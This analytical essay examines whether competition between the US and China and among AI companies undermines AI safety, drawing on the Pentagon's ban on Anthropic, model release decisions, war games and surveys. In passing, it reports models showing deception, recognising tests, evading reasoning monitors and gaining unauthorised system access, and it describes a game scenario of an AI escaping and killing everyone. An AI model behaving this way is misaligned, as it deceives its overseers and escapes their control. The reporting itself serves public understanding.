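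In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. Pentagon officials say Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions. After months of talks, only the two limits remained.

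Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, but it had not accepted. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

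The Pentagon objected to giving a company a say in military operations. Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon does not dictate how the armed forces use its missiles. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company for permission in real time if it needed an exception. He told CBS News, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." The Pentagon offered to acknowledge in writing the existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Anthropic thought the accompanying legal language would let the military ignore them.

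The Pentagon was right that an elected government should not have to call a supplier during an attack. But a supplier can refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another company's models.

### The ban

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other companies had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

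Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, though the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, the first for an American company. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

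Anthropic sued under two laws and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. A week later Michael said the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

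On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

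The courts disagree about whether the ban was legal but agree on what led to it. The appeals court also stated that the designation arose from Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses, in an April order reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

### The Air Force letter

The Pentagon found the ban hard to carry out. Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but later memoranda moved it to 2 September and then 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that the April memorandum was almost identical to the March one but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

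On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic's products, report what they found by 1 August and remove everything by 1 September. This was difficult because software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program depends on Anthropic's Claude. The law firm Mayer Brown warned in *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) that even offices within the same agency were asking contractors to certify different things.

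Within a month the Air Force told contractors to "stand by". They did not have to remove Anthropic's products for the moment, though the outcome of the lawsuits could change that. A Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary and said the wider ban was absolute. In September the Pentagon still expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

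Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept using Mythos "experimentally" to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A former senior official said giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that some officials also believed Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for defence. Anthropic insisted on limits, but fear of rivals strengthened its position because the government could not easily do without the company's best model.

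The pressure on Anthropic was military, but Hegseth's main complaint was that the company wanted a veto over operations. His announcement of the ban did not mention China. Rivalry was still part of the context, since Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described him as wanting to adopt AI faster than adversaries such as China. But a defence secretary who disliked taking instructions from companies might have acted the same way without any rival.

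We can also learn little about AGI from the dispute. Neither side argued about how long to test a model before release or whether to train a stronger one. If the armed forces put an unreliable model in charge of weapons, the likely result is a deadly accident rather than a loss of control over AI as a whole. The threat to use the Defense Production Act matters more in the long run, because a government that would force a company to supply a model without restrictions might also try to force the release of a model the company considered unsafe.

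### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Altman said the agreement protected the same two limits, and OpenAI published some of the terms.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not direct weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
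| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | Surveillance must follow existing law, with a later clause against deliberate domestic surveillance |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | Cloud access only, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |

Anthropic's limits were stricter on paper, but OpenAI had more ways to enforce its own. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, which makes them hard to put inside a drone, and the company can run software to detect forbidden uses. However, much of what OpenAI forbids depends on what the law and Pentagon policy already forbid. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so later changes would not weaken it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reported that observers still suspected OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, because Hegseth had refused to concede the same points to Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Anthropic's chief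 executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's protections "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

Altman soon admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement, and the clause on domestic surveillance came afterwards. In May several other large technology companies accepted "any lawful use" on classified networks, as the New York Times reported in *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (2026).

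A buyer with several suppliers can weaken safety terms if just one of them accepts. The competition here was between companies, but they were competing for a military customer, so this case fits the fourth link better than the hurried launch of GPT-4o.

Commercial pressure also worked in the other direction, since a company whose customers and staff care about safety can lose money by giving way. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but downloads of its consumer app surged after it refused, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that the refusal could help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers before an expected stock-market listing. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a legal brief supporting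 it.

### Models that companies held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

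OpenAI's decision to wait is good evidence against the fourth link, because the company had close competitors and a finished product. Waiting also had commercial benefits, since customers don't want an AI agent that deceives them or acts without their authorisation. This suggests that competition does not always work against safety.

The delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks but did about as well on most alignment tests. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good results are less reassuring when a model can recognise a test.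 A company that shelves a model may also still use it for its own research, where nobody outside can see what it does.

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it offered the model for defensive cybersecurity work instead of putting it on general sale, mainly because it was concerned that attackers would misuse it. It had already briefed senior officials before the announcement. Like OpenAI, Anthropic accepted a delay in a competitive market, though it also gained attention and goodwill in Washington soon after the ban.

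### Limits that companies might share

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

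Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Companies already calculate perplexity during training, before they have turned a model into a product, so they could notice that a model was about to pass a limit in time to stop.

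Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore use it to keep improving its models, but it would then know less about their goals.

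The proposal supports the idea that competition limits what a company will do alone, since the leaders of both companies now seek joint restraint that neither promises by itself. It also suggests that they think each company would hold back if the others did. But a company can propose a limit without giving anything up, and one near the front could benefit from rules that slowed everybody. OpenAI would show its commitment by delaying a profitable model because of an agreed limit. An agreement among American companies alone would also leave Chinese developers free to catch up.

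### Safe because the models are weak

Under the policy that replaced its promise to pause, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models. On 20 October, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, published a review of the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

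METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

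If METR is right, the main protection disappears as models improve. Racing would then raise the risk even if companies did not shorten testing, because their models would become dangerous before the safeguards were ready. A slower pace would help only if companies used the extra time to improve the safeguards. However, Anthropic gave an outside group access to unpublished evidence and let it publish harsh criticism. A company that cared only about winning would have little reason to do this, unless it thought openness would reassure customers and regulators.

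### What companies would do without rivals

None of these cases shows how a company would have acted without rivals, because no leading developer has been in that position. The closest comparison is OpenAI before and after its competitors caught up. It tested GPT-4 for six months when it had a large lead, and later tested some models for days. Competition could explain the change, but over the same years OpenAI also automated its tests, began releasing models more often with smaller changes between them, and grew from a research laboratory into a business with hundreds of millions of users.

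The cases of restraint are equally ambiguous. Without rivals, OpenAI might have spent a year fixing GPT-6.1 Astra, or it might have released the model on time because dissatisfied customers would have had nowhere else to go. A company without rivals might also have raised much less money and built weaker models, which would have needed less testing.

The public record is also selective. Journalists hear about hurried tests from unhappy employees, and companies announce the delays that make them look responsible. A manager's quiet decision to allow or refuse another two weeks of testing is rarely reported.

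Separating military pressure from commercial pressure would require a case in which one changed and the other did not. The ban on Anthropic comes close, because from March 2026 the company lost most of its military business but still faced the same commercial competitors. If military demand had been driving its pace, losing a contract worth up to $200 million should have slowed it down, but no slowdown was visible. It announced Mythos within six weeks, and by December its models were still among the strongest in the world. The comparison isn't clean, because Anthropic must have trained Mythos largely before the ban, the National Security Agency remained a user, and the company may have hoped to win the Pentagon back.

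## Role-play exercises and surveys

Formal models assume that rivals calculate their best move, whereas people in a role-play exercise usually have to decide in a hurry and can bluff, misread each other or lose patience. Surveys measure how soon people expect AGI and how much they fear it, which matters because leaders act on what they believe.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Academics designed Intelligence Rising, a board game about the development of advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually has four teams, which play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four or five hours. The designers also made an online version, but found that players tended to lose interest or work on their email.

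*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described an early version of the exercise for eight players. Two played the American president and secretary of defense, two played their Chinese counterparts, and the other four played the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn the players negotiated, then took some actions in public and others in secret.

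Each organisation had a limited supply of AI "talent" to divide between research and products. A technology tree set which earlier discoveries each advanced technology required. A team rolled one die for each unit of talent it put into a project, so even a large effort could fail. The game also tracked "world chaos", a rough measure of the instability AI was causing.

Dice determine whether research succeeds, but the facilitator decides much of what follows, such as how the rest of the world reacts when a team offers a treaty or blocks a rival's supplies. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's understanding of the world. They tried to correct for this by following AI research closely and letting players dispute the rulings afterwards. One free-form game, which another facilitator could easily have ended differently, finished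 in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income, and China preparing to found a small city on Mars. AGI existed, and sources in the game were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

### A session in Paris

In August 2025 TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a role-play exercise in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After an hour, the game had reached 2026 and the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

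A series of research successes then put human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned the players that a catastrophe was now inevitable, but they distrusted each other and kept racing. Later in 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found software flaws that let it escape, and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

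The players' choices are more informative than the extinction that ended the game, which depended much more on the rules. Twelve well-informed people decided to cut off a rival and neglect safety, even after a warning. As TIME points out, the game's designers believe that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and they built both beliefs into the game. If alignment is easier than they think, the same choices might have led to a safe AGI. Gruetzemacher also had a reason to run a dramatic game, since he said he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things can go wrong.

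Real decisions have sometimes gone the other way. Trump later let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite having close competitors. The players in Paris had no chip company lobbying them for export licences and no customers who might complain about a deceptive product. They also suffered no real losses when the world ended in the game.

### Patterns across 43 games

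In 2024 the designers published lessons from 43 games run over four years. Axios reports that in the games a race "generally emerges" between the technology companies, which stress safety when talking to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the designers have become more concerned about this over time.

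Cooperation was also common. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate.

These findings offer some support for the fourth link, because competing players neglected safety. But the race was usually between companies, so the games also support the commercial explanation. Governments that had fallen behind launched attacks, which matches what Katzke and Futerman expected from reasoning alone, though the players may have reasoned in much the same way.

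Words such as "generally", "often" and "sometimes" give a rough idea of frequency, but they come from the facilitators' experience and can't be turned into a probability. Even an exact count would be weak evidence about a real race, because the 43 games share many rules and assumptions and so are much less informative than 43 separate historical cases would be.

Gruetzemacher also told Axios that the conditions for a race are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. If so, the outcome depends heavily on who is president, as well as on rivalry between the two countries. He added that safety can still get priority when a government treats it as part of national security. Trump did something like this in his June 2026 memorandum, which directed agencies to prioritise research into controllable AI.

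### RAND's exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and focus on a single crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format for 10 to 16 people, whom RAND chooses for their careers and knowledge. In many runs, they play senior members of the US National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The participants hear about a crisis, discuss it, receive an update, and recommend to the president what to do.

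The team had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios when team member Girven described the project in October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of exercises. Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Many of the scenarios have little to do with racing. In *Infinite Potential*, for example, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) had 119 people in ten exercises respond to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create.

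*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the claim about racing. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help.

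Participants often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures fit the third link, in which a government would remove obstacles for its developers because a rival is close.

Participants disagreed about how aggressively to respond. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

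People who had read the same intelligence therefore gave opposite advice, depending on how much they thought the winner would gain and how dangerous they thought AGI was. The same two quantities matter most in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The exercise suggests that real advisers might weigh them too, but six runs are too few to show which side would win the argument.

Two Moonshots can't show whether China is racing, because participants start from the premise that it is. The imagined budget is less alarming than it sounds, since four American companies planned to spend more than three times as much in 2026. RAND could measure the effect of rivalry more directly by giving half of its groups the same American breakthrough without the Chinese programme. If those groups were just as keen to relax energy rules, the Chinese programme would not be the reason.

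Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how rivalry could make an AI accident worse. In four runs, participants faced a huge cyberattack that the government could not trace. Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in the game, participants learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had caused the attack. A government that had retaliated against China by then would have been fighting the wrong enemy. This supports the case for the US-China incident channel.

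US officials have held similar exercises within government. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started a planning process in 2022 to prepare for AGI. Officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies met in the White House Situation Room and worked through how the United States and China might act, "playing them against each other". The details are classified. The meetings show that the US government was thinking about AGI as a contest with China at least two years before Congress's advisers proposed a Manhattan Project for it, but not that it tried to build AGI. Sullivan argues that winning is pointless without safety.

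### A race in the laboratory

Behavioural scientists have tested a much simpler race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiment paired them as companies competing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. They could see each other's last move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

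The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. They also measured each person's general attitude to risk beforehand, to distinguish people who were already inclined to take risks from those who took them because of the race. Players acted less safely when they fell behind.

This agrees with the models in which a state that is behind has more reason to gamble than the leader. In a race to AGI, the country most likely to take dangerous risks might be whichever one believes it is behind.

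In the experiment, a reckless player endangered only its own progress, whereas a disaster with AGI could kill everyone, including people in the country that had been careful. Players might take more risks if others shared the harm, or fewer if they thought human survival was at stake. The players also acted as companies with no army to supply or enemy to fear, so the experiment tests competition in general, not military competition.

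Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* describes plans for paid experiments that add regulation, including safety agreements and rewards for good behaviour. Evidence that such agreements work even for players who have fallen behind would be useful to negotiators, because the weaker side is most tempted to cheat.

### How well games predict

Role-play has a reasonable record of predicting some kinds of decision. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast what the parties to real conflicts would do. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with each other forecast the decisions much more accurately.

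That result is encouraging, but the researchers could score those forecasts because they knew how the conflicts had ended. Nobody can yet score a forecast about an AGI race. Players in those exercises also knew roughly what a strike or a border dispute involved, whereas players in an AGI exercise have to rely on the facilitator's description of what the technology can do.

In work cited by Avin and colleagues, people given the same information made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were told to play. Someone asked to play a defence secretary may look for threats because the role seems to require it. Real defence secretaries may do the same, so this bias does not necessarily make a game less realistic.

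A harder problem is that people who join an AGI exercise probably take AGI more seriously than the average official. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, told TIME in 2025 that most people in the administration considered an intelligence explosion overblown and unlikely. A real Situation Room meeting might therefore spend much less time on AGI than RAND's participants did. Gruetzemacher has said he would like to run his game for members of the Trump administration, which would at least show whether they play differently.

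### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and others surveyed the 2,778 experts whose answers Rendall and colleagues cite. GPT-4 was the strongest public model at the time, so the answers are best read as a record of what researchers believed then. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and they may have been more interested in the future of AI than those who did not.

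The researchers' combined estimate was a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. When asked about jobs, however, the researchers gave 2116 as the date by which there was a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through.

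Rendall and colleagues add that more than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. A government that believed this would have good reason to fear coming second, because a one-year lead could soon amount to ten years of progress at the earlier pace.

The median estimates of the risk of extinction depended on the wording of the question:

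| What respondents estimated | Median |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% |

The last outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, and the mention of losing control seems to have raised the estimates of those who saw it. The medians are good evidence that many AI researchers took extinction seriously in 2023, but the difference between 5% and 10% may mean very little.

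### How forecasts have moved

People now expect AGI sooner than they did then. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many people expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here. According to TIME, Sam Altman expected the first AGI during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Croxton attributes forecasts of superintelligence as soon as 2027 to AI speeding up research, which could start a runaway loop.

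The change in forecasts is smaller than the 20 years between 2047 and 2027. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. The newer forecast of "as soon as 2027" is the early end of a range, though it is still bolder because it concerns superintelligence. The experts in a news article are also not a representative sample. Repeating the 2023 questions would show how far the typical researcher has moved.

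Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could encourage a race. A government that expects AGI in 20 years can wait to see what its rival does, but one that expects it next year may feel it has to act at once. By the same logic, officials who dismissed an intelligence explosion in 2025 had less reason to race, whatever they said about beating China.

### What the public prefers

In American polls, people have generally preferred caution, even when the question mentions competition with other countries. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that favours slower AI development, polled about a thousand voters. Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

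When the poll asked more directly about China, half of the voters wanted the United States to use its lead, through safety restrictions and testing, to stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage.

The wording probably increased support for the cautious answers. The careful approach included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter mainly worried about China could choose it for that reason. The option that half of the voters chose also assumed that the United States could stop other countries, which would remove the main argument for racing. A voter who thought China would carry on regardless had no good way to say so.

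In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question did not mention China. A pollster could test how much the rivalry affects people's answers by asking everyone the same question, but first telling half of them that China was about to overtake the United States in AI.

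Both polls predate the late-2026 forecasts of superintelligence, which could have made people more cautious or more anxious to win. Still, the polls suggest that voters were not pushing the government to race. When Trump dropped the draft order on safety reviews in 2026, he went against what most Americans had told pollsters they wanted.

### The risk that racing adds

None of these surveys measures how much racing adds to existential risk. The researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated the risk from AI as a whole, including any risk that would remain if the United States and China were close allies. The closest question was which pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. But that question was about speed, not rivalry, and someone who wants faster progress to cure diseases might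 still think a military race would be a disaster.

Confusing the two kinds of risk can distort an argument. Roussel and colleagues used surveys of this sort to support their assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and a pause carries none. But the researchers surveyed were not asked to imagine a world without a race, and many presumably thought some of the danger would remain without one. If so, the surveys can't justify attributing the whole 15% to racing.

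A better survey would ask each expert to estimate existential risk twice, once assuming the United States and China race and once assuming they don't. An expert who answered 10% and 2% would attribute eight percentage points of risk to the race. An expert who thought alignment was impossible might answer 90% both times, and would be far more worried about AI but see no additional danger in racing.
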